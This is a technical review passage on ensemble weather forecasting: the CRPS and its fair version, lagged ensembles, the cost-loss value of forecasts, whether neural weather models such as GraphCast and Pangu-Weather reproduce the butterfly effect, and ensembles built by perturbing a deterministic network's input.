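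Suppose an ensemble's two runs predict 14°C and 20°C, and the temperature turns out to be 18°C. The runs miss by 4 and 2 degrees, so the first term is 3. Two random draws from the ensemble differ by 0 half the time and by 6 half the time, which averages 3, and half of that is 1.5. The CRPS is 3 − 1.5, or 1.5°C.

The pair scores 1.5 for any outcome between 14°C and 20°C. A single forecast of 17°C would score anywhere from 0 to 3 over that range. It would have scored better than the pair on this day, with an error of 1. Outside the range, the pair scores 1.5 better than the single forecast.

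Because of the factor of one half, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. If that distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2°C, the average CRPS is 1.13°C for a large perfect ensemble, 1.60°C for the best possible single forecast, and 2.26°C for a randomly chosen member.

Part of this gap is unfair to the single run, because the CRPS scores it as if it were a certain forecast. If the forecaster puts a normal distribution of the right width around the best single value, the score also drops to 1.13°C. Comparing raw runs by CRPS therefore favours the ensemble, much as comparing forecasts by squared error favours the smoother one.

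### The fair version for small ensembles

With $M$ members, the usual way to calculate the CRPS is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The double sum includes the difference between each member and itself, which is always zero. These $M$ zeros make the ensemble look narrower than the distribution that produced its members. For a consistent ensemble, the average score is therefore too high by a factor of $1+1/M$, an excess of 50% for two members, 10% for ten and 2% for fifty.

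The usual CRPS formula also favours ensembles with too little spread. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score fair if statistically consistent ensembles do best on average, and the usual CRPS does not meet this definition. With normally distributed errors, a two-member ensemble gets its best average score with 38% of the correct spread, a ten-member ensemble with 83%, and a fifty-member ensemble with 96%.

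The fair CRPS replaces $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, which leaves each run's comparison with itself out of the average. For the two runs above, it gives 3 − 3 = 0. This looks like a perfect score even though neither run was right, so the fair CRPS is meaningful only when averaged over many cases.

Giving two ensembles the same number of members does not remove the bias. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) points out that the bias depends on the spread, so it is still larger for the wider of two four-member ensembles.

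The correction assumes that the members are independent draws. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a probabilistic neural model from Google DeepMind, reports the usual CRPS because its larger ensembles start several members from each of a limited set of perturbed analyses, and the fair formula would treat these members as independent. The fair score also estimates how good an unlimited ensemble would be, so a user with only ten members may care more about the usual score, which measures how good those ten are.

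### Ensembles from successive start times

In 2024, the best-known neural models gave single forecasts, and their developers mostly compared them with physics-based runs by root-mean-square error. Brenowitz and colleagues wanted to compare models as ensembles without choosing perturbations for each one. They revived Hoffman and Kalnay's 1983 lagged ensemble, which treats forecasts from successive start times as members.

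Brenowitz and colleagues built each ensemble from nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. Four began before the nominal start and four after it, so a nominal five-day forecast combined lead times from three to seven days. A forecaster could not do this in real time, because the later analyses would not exist yet, but it works for past dates. They applied the method to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather (another neural model), and ECMWF's HRES, with start dates from January to October 2018 and ERA5 as the truth.

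As single forecasts, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both beat HRES, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. As lagged ensembles, the three were almost tied. For the 500 hPa height, Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many lead times, although GraphCast had the lower error as a single forecast. GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread than the others for a given error of the ensemble mean.

Brenowitz and colleagues suspected GraphCast's training, which penalises squared error over forecasts of up to three days. A network trained this way learns to leave out whatever it cannot predict three days ahead. To test this, they trained versions of a third network, SFNO, on sequences of different lengths, from a single six-hour step to about three days. Longer sequences greatly reduced the error of single forecasts. The CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less, and the spread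 fell sharply. The small gain in CRPS may be overstated, because this test used the usual formula, which favours narrow ensembles.

Lagged ensembles have their own bias. When Brenowitz and colleagues applied the method to the IFS, the lagged ensemble's score at five days rose and fell with that of ECMWF's real ensemble, but was better on average because some members had shorter lead times. Those members are more accurate than the rest, so the spread may not match the error even in a good model. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, call the resulting scores decidedly optimistic.

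Subich and colleagues later repeated the nine-forecast test with their sharpened GraphCast on forecasts from 2022. The CRPS improved, while the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed. Versions trained on one step and on twelve steps had similar spread-error ratios for most variables at longer lead times. This qualifies the earlier findings about training, because it suggests that long training sequences reduce the spread mainly when the loss is plain squared error.

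Such a workaround is also less necessary now that several neural models produce their own ensembles, which researchers can score directly against IFS-ENS. ECMWF runs one of these models operationally. Brenowitz and colleagues themselves recommended standard ensemble scores for such systems.

### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

For models that give a single forecast, Gneiting and colleagues use only the forecast value for the lead time being evaluated. At each grid point, they collect a year of forecasts and outcomes and find the probability distributions that give the lowest average CRPS. The only restriction is that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower distribution. They call this lowest average the potential CRPS. A fixed distortion that keeps the forecasts in the same order does not change this score, so a model is neither rewarded nor penalized for always halving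 its departures from normal.

In a simulation, several forecasters received the same information. The one who forecast the mean had the lowest root-mean-square error, 7.6 compared with 7.8 for the one who forecast the median. The one who forecast the median had the lower absolute error, 5.0 compared with 5.1. Both had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

With real forecasts for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on this score for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time tested from one to ten days. Both models started from the IFS analysis, which was also used as the truth for scoring them. The near-tie in the lagged test is therefore not conclusive for GraphCast.

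Gneiting and colleagues also compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. The two were close overall, but the ensemble tended to do better at seven and ten days, even though the probabilities for HRES had the benefit of hindsight. At those lead times, the ensemble contained information about the day's uncertainty that a single forecast value did not.

Scoring only the days on which a record fell also favours models that predict records too often, because their false alarms never count. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring the probabilities of extreme values on all days. With this method, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they tested. The paper also describes a parallel comparison for 2022, in which all models shared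 the same analyses. HRES was best when only the record days counted, but when all days counted it was best only at short lead times. The neural models missed more records than HRES but raised fewer false alarms.

### What a forecast is worth to its user

A user who has to make a decision may not care about any of these scores. Suppose a harbour operator can secure the boats for €10,000, and an unprepared harbour would lose €100,000 in a storm. Write $C$ for the cost of protection, $L$ for the loss it prevents and $p$ for the probability of a storm. Acting costs $C$ for certain, and waiting costs $pL$ on average, so it pays to act when

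$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Bringing the boats in costs the operator €10,000, and a storm would cost €100,000 if they were left out, so acting is worthwhile when the chance of a storm is above 10%. If 10 of 50 members bring a storm to the harbour and the probabilities are reliable, the chance is 20%, and waiting costs €20,000 on average, twice the cost of acting. The control run may well be among the 40 members with no storm, in which case an operator who relied on it alone would leave the boats out. A neighbour with the same cost of acting but only €20,000 to lose has a threshold of 50% and would be right to do nothing given the same ensemble forecast.

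The operator could also use the control run's past record. Suppose that when the run forecasts no storm, the chance of a storm is 20% on one in five days and 1% on the others. Storms then occur on 4.8% of these days overall, which is below the threshold, so an operator relying on the record never acts. Over 100 such days, the expected losses are €480,000. If an ensemble identifies the 20 riskier days, the operator can protect on those days alone. The expected total then falls to €280,000, with €200,000 spent on protection and €80,000 in losses on the other days.

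The CRPS is related to this rule. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, measures value as the share of the possible savings that a forecast delivers, from 0 for climatology to 1 for perfect knowledge. Averaging this value over users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, and then over all possible weather events, gives the improvement in CRPS over climatology. Real users are probably not spread so evenly. Users with much to lose have low thresholds, and Richardson finds that they benefit significantly from increasing the ensemble well beyond 50 members, though the average user gains little.

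The rule also treats every decision separately, but an operator who secures the boats at a 10% threshold will usually do so unnecessarily, and may stop. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds users who lose trust after repeated false alarms and losses that build up over successive events. Its estimates of value depend heavily on these assumptions.

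### The case for a single run

A centre can use a fixed amount of computing for many coarse runs or one fine run. Halving the horizontal grid spacing requires four times as many points and about twice as many time steps, so the finer run needs roughly as much computing as eight coarse ones. The finer grid can resolve storms and mountain winds that are missing from every member of the coarse ensemble.

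*On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) tested this trade-off with US forecasts of the 500 hPa height from spring 1999. It compared 14 coarse runs with a single run at twice the resolution, which took about as much computing as the 14 together. One day ahead, users with thresholds between about 20% and 50% got more value from the single run, and most others got more from the ensemble. By day five, nearly all users got more value from the ensemble.

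Some of the ensemble's advantage came from offering many probability levels instead of a yes or no. When Zhu and colleagues compared the single high-resolution forecast's hits and false alarms with the ensemble's at a similar level, the single forecast did better for the first four days. But the 500 hPa height is a smooth field, so we can learn little from this result about thunderstorms, for which resolution matters more.

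This trade-off has become less pressing. In June 2023, ECMWF reduced its ensemble's grid spacing from 18 km to 9 km, matching its single forecast (*Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*). Mylne (2025) describes Met Office plans to refine its UK ensemble from 2.2 km to 1.5 km starting in 2026 and make it the country's primary forecast. Neural models take so little computing time that saving it is a weak reason to run one only once.

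A better argument for the single run is that it is physically consistent. Its rain falls along its own fronts, its winds fit its pressure field, and a forecaster can follow one storm from hour to hour or feed the run into a flood model. The ensemble mean has none of these advantages. Each physics-based member has them, but someone has to choose which member to show. Early in the forecast, the control run is the natural choice because it starts from the best analysis. At ECMWF, users also receive it before the perturbed members.

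The Met Office's *Using our models to forecast weather* says that the public will continue to get a single, deterministic forecast even as the office moves to ensembles. The Met Office's *why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* summarises a review of 25 years of research, which concluded that people understand probabilities and may make better decisions with them. The old argument that the public needs a single forecast because people cannot handle probabilities therefore looks weak.

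For someone who wants only tomorrow's most likely temperature, the single run is nearly as good as the ensemble, since the control run and the ensemble mean barely differ on the first day. The ensemble is more useful to the harbour operator. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, users with thresholds as low as 10% got more value from the coarse ensemble than from the finer single run, even one day ahead.

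## How neural weather models respond to small changes in the initial state

A physics-based model amplifies a small change in its initial state because the equations it solves do. A neural network amplifies such a change only if its training rewarded doing so, and the usual training rewards this only for changes large enough to show up in the analyses.

### Squared-error training and the conditional mean

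Most deterministic neural models learn by minimising the squared difference between their forecast and the analysis for the later time, averaged over decades of examples. As with any forecast judged by squared error, the best output is the average of everything that could follow the input. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) derives this for a network with unlimited data and capacity, which would learn the function

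$$g(x) = E[X_{t+\Delta t}\mid X_t = x]$$

Here $X_t$ is the state that the network receives and $\Delta t$ is its time step. This is why GraphCast blurs small features, an effect that Subich and colleagues measured. Pangu-Weather minimises the absolute error instead, which favours the conditional median of each value. The median also leaves out most unpredictable detail, but it can jump where the mean changes gradually.

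The model's input is an analysis, and many true states are consistent with the same analysis. Suppose the noon temperature in a city is 8°C if a cold front has arrived and 18°C if it has stalled, and the front arrives by noon only if its true starting position $x$ is above zero. If $x$ is measured in units of the typical analysis error and the true position is normally distributed around the analysed position $\hat{x}$, the mean noon temperature given the analysis is $18 - 10\,\Phi(\hat{x})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

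| Analysed position | One run of a perfect physics-based model | Ideal network |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18°C | 16.4°C |
| −0.01 | 18°C | 13.04°C |
| +0.01 | 8°C | 12.96°C |
| +1 | 8°C | 9.6°C |

Moving the front from −0.01 to +0.01, a shift of 2% of the analysis error, changes the physics-based forecast by 10°C and the network's by less than 0.1°C. The network's small response is correct, because such a small shift hardly changes what a forecaster can expect. A shift as large as the analysis error does change what a forecaster can expect, and it moves the network's forecast by about 3.4°C.

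The network's single forecast also equals the average of many physics-based runs started from correctly perturbed analyses, so perturbing the network's input and averaging again would smooth the forecast twice. For an analysed position of +1, this second average gives 10.4°C instead of the correct 9.6°C.

A model can have a low squared error without having learned how outcomes vary. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* tests this on a random process with 100 possible states. One network learned to minimise squared error and another learned the probability of each next state. Their root-mean-square errors were almost the same, 0.579 and 0.577, but only the second network reproduced the probabilities.

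### Why later steps are not exact conditional means

To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as input. Suppose each state contains everything that matters for the next one. The conditional mean after two steps is then the average of $g$ over all the states possible after one step, whereas the network applies $g$ to the average of those states:

$$E[X_2\mid X_0=x] = E[g(X_1)\mid X_0=x] \;\neq\; g\big(E[X_1\mid X_0=x]\big) = g(g(x))$$

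The two sides are equal if $g$ is linear. Otherwise they generally differ, for the same reason that an ensemble mean differs from the control run.

The values 0.5 and 1.5 from the earlier example with $f(x) = x^2$ could also be two equally likely states after a network's first step. A network that predicts the one-step mean perfectly would then output 1. If the next step squares the state, the network gets 1 again, while the average of the two squared states is 1.25. The average of several solutions of nonlinear equations is generally not a solution, so even a perfect one-step mean is a slightly unnatural state to continue from.

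Developers reduce the mismatch by training over several steps. GraphCast is trained on forecasts of up to three days and NeuralGCM on forecasts of up to five, while Pangu-Weather is trained on single steps. (NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes.) But the same parameters have to serve every lead time in the training window, and beyond that window the training does not make the forecast a conditional mean.

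GraphCast's forecasts at day ten depart from normal much more than a conditional mean would. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim, cites an evaluation in which the forecasts' departures were only 7% weaker than those in the IFS analyses. In a perfect ensemble, the ratio of the mean's departures to real ones equals the mean's correlation with the outcome. ECMWF's ensemble mean has a correlation of about 0.6 at day ten for the 500 hPa height, so a conditional mean of similar skill would have departures about 40% weaker than real ones. A deterministic network can therefore resemble an ensemble mean early in the forecast and a single run later.

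### Tiny perturbations in six neural models

In a pilot study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather did not amplify tiny perturbations quickly. Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, NeuralGCM, Aurora, FourCastNet 2 and GenCast. Aurora is a much larger network whose training also included forecasts and climate simulations. FourCastNet 2 represents the atmosphere as waves on a sphere. GenCast is probabilistic, so they gave all its ensemble members the same random numbers so that any differences came from the initial state.

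For comparison, Selz and Craig ran the physics-based ICON model on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. Every ensemble had five members and started on 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. The perturbations came from ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations, scaled down to 0.1% of their realistic size. Selz and Craig measured the differences between members with what they call the difference kinetic energy, the sum of the variances of the two horizontal wind components at 300 hPa, near the jet stream.

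In the first 12 hours of the 2.5 km ICON run, this energy grew roughly 100,000-fold. No neural model reproduced that growth in a physically consistent way. The neural models' results depended partly on whether they ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which most of them are designed for, or on an ordinary processor (CPU).

| Model and processor | First 12 hours | Apparent limit of predictability |
|---|---|---|
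| ICON | Very fast growth, mostly in areas of rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM on a CPU | Slow growth or a slight decrease | None |
| GraphCast on a GPU | Fast growth from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast on a CPU; NeuralGCM on a GPU | Weaker growth from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| FourCastNet 2 on a GPU; GenCast | Weak growth from numerical noise | Unclear |

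The limits come from a separate set of 45-day runs with ten perturbation sizes between 100% and 0.1%. The 2.5 km version of ICON required too much computation for these runs, so the finest grid was 20 km. A forecast counted as useful until its difference kinetic energy reached a quarter of the saturation level. In the models with no apparent limit, each tenfold reduction of the initial error added about the same number of days of useful forecast, down to the smallest perturbations.

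The location of the early differences helped distinguish physical growth from noise. In ICON, the differences followed the stages described earlier, starting where it rained and spreading mainly through air flowing out of the storms. Their pattern correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the spread of ECMWF's operational ensemble. In the neural models without fast growth, these correlations were above 0.5, and rotating winds dominated the growth. These models responded to a tiny perturbation as if it were an ordinary analysis error, scaled down.

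In the neural models that showed fast growth, the differences were spread fairly evenly over the map and had no connection with rain. At small scales, they stopped growing after 12 hours, at least ten times below the level where physical differences should saturate. FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM showed no fast growth when Selz and Craig ran them on a CPU, and GraphCast's differences shrank by a factor of about five. GPUs often calculate with fewer digits, and some of their operations can give slightly different results each time. The resulting errors can be larger than the perturbations being tested.

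Such noise can also produce an apparent limit of predictability. If the calculation adds an error of size $\eta$ near the start and errors then double every $D$ days, the earlier formula for the useful range becomes roughly

$$T \approx D\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{|\delta_0|+\eta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the tolerable error and $\delta_0$ the initial error. Shrinking $\delta_0$ far below $\eta$ gains almost nothing. The resulting limit comes from the computer's arithmetic, and a more precise calculation would extend it.

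From about 48 hours onwards, the differences between forecasts grew at similar rates in all the neural and physics-based models, doubling about once a day. The neural models therefore have sensitive dependence on the initial state, but not the butterfly effect.

### Noise in the input

Vonich and Hakim found the same distinction in GraphCast with a perturbation closer to a realistic size. They added random noise to the geopotential, which determines the pressure heights, at about a quarter of the typical error in ECMWF's analysis. In 20 pairs of forecasts from 2020, the difference in 500 hPa height first shrank, then doubled about once a day from day three until it saturated.

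In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) used far stronger noise, with a standard deviation equal to that of each variable. Aurora and SFNO, the network type behind FourCastNet 2, removed much of this noise and then produced realistic weather. Aurora also returned to realistic weather after starting from a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but later settled into unrealistic fields, while the noise severely disturbed GraphCast and the deterministic AIFS. In several models, the difference between the noisy and clean forecasts fell at first, then rose again within ten days as the two forecasts moved towards different weather.

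Real analyses never contain noise like this, so the experiment shows little about operational ensembles. It does show that neural models differ greatly in how they handle inputs unlike their training data, and one model may remove a perturbation that would ruin another's forecast.

The length of the time step may also affect how a model responds. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) links Pangu-Weather's damping of noise to its 24-hour step. A physics-based model advances in steps of seconds to minutes and has to calculate fast motions as they develop. A network that steps a whole day ahead can instead represent mainly the large, long-lived weather systems that remain predictable over that time.

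### The dispute over the cause

Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data and the loss function, the error measure that training minimises. They found that model size and architecture made almost no difference. The analyses used for training differ from the true atmosphere by the analysis error, which is 1,000 times the size of the perturbations in the test, so they contain no examples of how such tiny differences grow. By their account, a network trained on these analyses to minimise squared error learns to average over that uncertainty and should give nearly the same forecast for nearly the same analysis, as the models without fast growth do.

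Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect in neural models to a different property of the training data, coarse-graining. The data leave out small scales, fast changes and some variables altogether. Errors cannot grow through the missing motions, although the network can still learn their average effect on large weather systems. They argue that this also explains much of the accuracy of neural forecasts.

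They tested the idea on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere that Kühbacher and colleagues also used, which has eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. All the networks had the same architecture and minimised squared error, but they were trained on different parts of the data. One forecasting network received only the slow variables, every ten steps of the numerical solver. It forecast them well, and small perturbations grew at a rate that did not depend on their size. Another received all the variables at every solver step. Small perturbations grew very fast in this network, much as they do in the real equations, but its errors in the slow variables were about seven times as large as the first network's.

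Networks given only the slow variables still had no butterfly effect, even when the data included every solver step. With the coarsest data, perturbations of the slow variables grew exponentially at about one-eighth of the rate in the true system.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 at daily intervals predicted the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the same kind of network running forwards. Running backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time, and reversing these processes makes even the smallest errors grow rapidly. In Lorenz 96, networks lost the ability to run backwards once the training data included all the variables at every solver step. This supports the view that coarse data make the learned system much smoother than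 the real one.

They argue that the Lorenz 96 results count against the conditional mean as the main cause, because networks trained on squared error did produce fast growth when the data were complete. But the conditional-mean explanation also predicts this. If the input contains every variable exactly, only one outcome can follow, so the average is that outcome. Squared-error training averages over different outcomes only when information is missing. The experiment therefore rules out the loss function as a sufficient cause, but the loss function could still act together with incomplete data.

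Their stronger evidence on analysis errors comes from networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that uses no observations or data assimilation. PlaSim amplified tiny perturbations quickly, but the networks trained on its output at 6- or 24-hour intervals did not. This rapid growth can therefore disappear without analysis errors. Such errors may still be enough to remove it in networks trained on ERA5, where the data are both coarse and imperfect.

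Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite probabilistic networks, which lack the butterfly effect even though they do not forecast a conditional mean. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the tests used the same random numbers for every member. Two almost identical analyses have almost identical distributions of possible outcomes, so a network can turn the same random numbers into nearly the same outcome for both.

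### Pangu-Weather at shorter steps

The Pangu-Weather developers released four networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They meant the shorter-step networks only to fill the gaps between the longer steps, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously, using 16 ensemble members and one start date a month in 2020 and 2021.

Perturbations grew slowly with the 24-hour network, at a rate that did not depend on their size. With the 1-hour network, the smallest perturbations grew much faster, first at small scales and then at larger ones, similar to the growth in ICON. Forecasts had useful skill, defined as an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for the 500 hPa height, for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

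To exclude numerical noise, Hassanzadeh and colleagues calculated with higher precision than GPUs often use and confirmed that runs without a perturbation stayed identical. They also left out the regions poleward of 60°, where the short-step networks can become unstable. But they do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth was not always where it rained, and at the smallest scales the 1-hour network produced more variation than ERA5 contains.

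The loss of skill may also simply reflect the number of steps, since each one adds some error. The 1-hour network needs 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour network needs only nine to reach day nine. The network's developers already knew that shorter steps made forecasts less accurate. Part of the fast growth may also come from an unstable network rather than from better physics. The Lorenz 96 experiments avoid some of these problems because the true equations are known, so they are better evidence for the role of missing scales than the Pangu-Weather runs.

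In Selz and Craig's ICON runs on a coarse 80 km grid, the winds were about as smooth as those of most of the neural models, yet ICON still showed rapid early error growth and a limit to predictability. Smooth output alone therefore does not remove the butterfly effect. ICON still calculates convection at intervals of a few minutes at most and reacts to small changes in it, while a network can learn convection's average effect over several hours. The two sides agree that the explanation is in what the training data contain, and they disagree mainly about which gap in the data matters more.

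Closing the gap would be difficult. Selz and Craig suggest training a probabilistic network on physics-based ensembles started from tiny perturbations, but the network would work only for perturbations of the size used in training. They doubt that a finer reanalysis would be enough, because it would still contain large analysis errors. Training on one very long, detailed simulation might work in theory, but they consider the required simulation length and network size impractical. The network would also learn to imitate the simulation rather than the real atmosphere.

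### Spread from random numbers

Probabilistic models can produce ensemble spread without changing the analysis. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined how this spread develops in GenCast, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and a probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. They ran or obtained 50 members from each model for the same date in June 2021 and compared the 500 hPa winds with those in IFS-ENS.

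At wavelengths of about 4,000 km and longer, the spread grew realistically. GenCast's spread was close to that of IFS-ENS from its first output. The other three models began with less spread, reached a similar level after about 12 hours and stayed close to it. In all four models, the largest differences shifted towards larger weather systems over time, as they should.

The spread was less realistic at small scales. At about 400 km, the spread in IFS-ENS was already saturated at the start, while NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth as much and never caught up. Chen and colleagues conclude that neural models struggle to reproduce the fast initial growth of small errors, but most of the evidence comes from NeuralGCM. The other three models started with about as much spread as IFS-ENS, which left little growth to observe. NeuralGCM's 1.4° grid (about 150 km) also barely resolves 400 km features.

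In IFS-ENS, small-scale winds lost energy during the forecast. They lost less in NeuralGCM, and gained energy in GenCast and AIFS ENS. The latter two models draw an independent random number for each point of a grid, which may leave some unphysical noise in the forecast. FourCastNet 3 uses random fields that vary smoothly over space and time, and its small-scale energy stayed roughly constant.

A larger study of GenCast, led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, suggests that this was not limited to one summer day. The study compared a year of forecasts from 2021 with the IFS, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*. GenCast's spread grew realistically at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, but below about 400 km its energy levelled off like that of random noise. At those smaller scales, the rotating and diverging parts of the wind also became equally strong,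 which is another sign of noise. The researchers found the same pattern in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS.

GenCast still does well on the usual forecast scores, which mostly reflect larger scales. But a probabilistic model can have the right amount of small-scale spread even if the differences between its members at these scales are partly noise rather than different ways a group of storms might develop.

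### Could the networks be right?

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing growth may not be a defect, because small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly in the real atmosphere. Their evidence comes from the forecasts described earlier, which they ran with GraphCast from adjusted initial states for 732 start times in 2020. The adjustment reduced the squared error at day ten by 86% on average. In a smaller set adjusted over 32 days, the anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

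At day four, the adjustments to the initial state reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Differences in the models' inputs and grids may explain some of this gap. The gap still suggests that the adjustments partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors, rather than simply bringing the initial state closer to the truth.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) kept the initial state fixed and adjusted some of GraphCast's parameters separately for each forecast. Over ten days, this reduced the forecast loss by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the initial state instead. Adjusting both gave 80%, and allowing a different set of parameter changes for each day gave 87%. If adjusting the initial state produces a close fit to past weather, that therefore does not show that the original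 analysis was wrong, since adjusting the model works about as well.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the initial state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Measured by the error in 500 hPa height, the benefit fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Much of the original improvement was thus specific to GraphCast. They now call their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts uncertain, because they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

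The favourable interpretation is still possible, but these forecasts no longer give it much support. The fast growth of small differences in ICON is also a model result, and nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same state. But ICON produces this growth on four different grids and through a known physical process, while the neural models give different results from one another, and sometimes the same model gives a different result on another processor. The physics-based models are therefore the better guide to the ultimate limit of predictability.

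### Perturbations of realistic size

Perturbations of 0.1% of the expected analysis error are far smaller than those forecasters use. In Selz and Craig's runs, perturbations between about 10% and 100% of realistic size grew at a steady rate in the neural models, as they did in ICON. These perturbations were large enough that numerical noise no longer mattered. In the 2023 pilot study, Pangu-Weather had already broadly agreed with physics-based runs at realistic perturbation sizes, though with some deficits. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found similar agreement for large perturbations in their own ERA5 network, using start dates spread over two years.

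This fits the earlier estimate that analyses would have to become about ten times as accurate before the butterfly effect began to limit forecasts. Nobody has yet shown that the lack of a butterfly effect makes neural forecasts or ensembles worse at present error levels. An ensemble whose perturbations grow at a realistic rate can still have the wrong spread, because the network may damp part of a perturbation before the rest starts to grow.

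Selz and Craig also name situations in which small-scale errors might matter sooner than usual. One is widespread thunderstorms over North America, which can disturb the jet stream and spoil forecasts far downstream. Another is when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm. Their start date did have strong thunderstorms over North America, but they measured only how the forecasts diverged from each other, not how well they matched the weather that followed.

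## Making an ensemble by perturbing the input of a deterministic neural model

A deterministic network can produce an ensemble in the same way as a physics-based model. A forecaster adds $M$ different perturbations $d_i$ to the analysis $x_a$, runs the same trained network on each version and collects the outputs:

$$x_i(t) = g_t(x_a + d_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,M$$

Here $g_t$ is the network, with its parameters fixed, applied as many times as it takes to reach lead time $t$.

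The main attraction is that this method takes little computation. The network needs no retraining, and *Pangu-Weather* (2022), an early description of that model, reports that it runs more than 10,000 times faster than the IFS. Mahesh and colleagues needed about a minute for a two-week forecast with SFNO, so 50 members would take less than an hour on one graphics processor. Breeding the perturbations over three six-hour cycles, each with a perturbed and an unperturbed run, adds at most six steps to the 40 in a ten-day forecast.

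### What the method leaves out

*Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (Bülte, Horat and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ensembles leave out model error. Pangu-Weather's developers considered perturbing the network's parameters as well, but decided against it. The network has hundreds of millions of parameters, which, unlike a parametrisation's coefficients, have no physical meaning and depend on chance in training.

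Training on squared error removes some of the initial uncertainty too. In the cold-front example, if the analysis puts the front at the dividing line, 8°C and 18°C are equally likely and the correct standard deviation is 5°C. The ideal network forecasts $18 - 10\,\Phi(\hat{x})$ for an analysed position $\hat{x}$. When $\hat{x}$ varies by the typical analysis error, $\Phi(\hat{x})$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the members are spread evenly between 8°C and 18°C, with a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{12}$, or 2.9°C.

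So the ensemble has only 58% of the spread it should have, even though the network and the perturbations are both as good as they can be. Spread is missing because the network averages over part of the uncertainty, and perturbing its input doesn't recover that part. Real networks don't predict the exact conditional mean, especially at later lead times, so the amount of missing spread will differ between models.

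### Three kinds of perturbation in Pangu-Weather

Bülte and colleagues ran 50-member Pangu-Weather ensembles from every day of 2022 and scored them against ERA5 over Europe, up to almost eight days ahead. The simplest version added an independent random number to each variable at every grid point, with a standard deviation equal to 0.1% of the variable's own. In early tests this worked better than the 30% that other researchers had used for the first FourCastNet.

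Another version started from the 50 perturbed initial states of ECMWF's ensemble. For the remaining version, they picked two ERA5 states at random from the same month of different years and scaled the difference between them to a fixed size. This random field is unrelated to the day's weather, but it keeps the balance between wind and pressure because both original states have it.

They also tested Pangu-Weather's single run with an error distribution added afterwards. They trained a small network on forecasts from 2018 to 2021 to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from the forecast and the location. The table gives the average CRPS, in °C, for temperature about 1.5 km up.

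| Forecast | 6–48 hours | 48–120 hours | 120 hours and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Pangu-Weather, independent noise | 0.57 | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Pangu-Weather, ECMWF's initial states | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| Pangu-Weather, random fields | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Pangu-Weather, single run with estimated errors | 0.41 | 0.79 | 1.48 |

Adding independent noise to the input produced an ensemble that scored little better than a forecast with no spread. Its scores are 36–39% worse than those of the single run with estimated errors, and a forecast with no spread would score 41% worse if errors were normally distributed.

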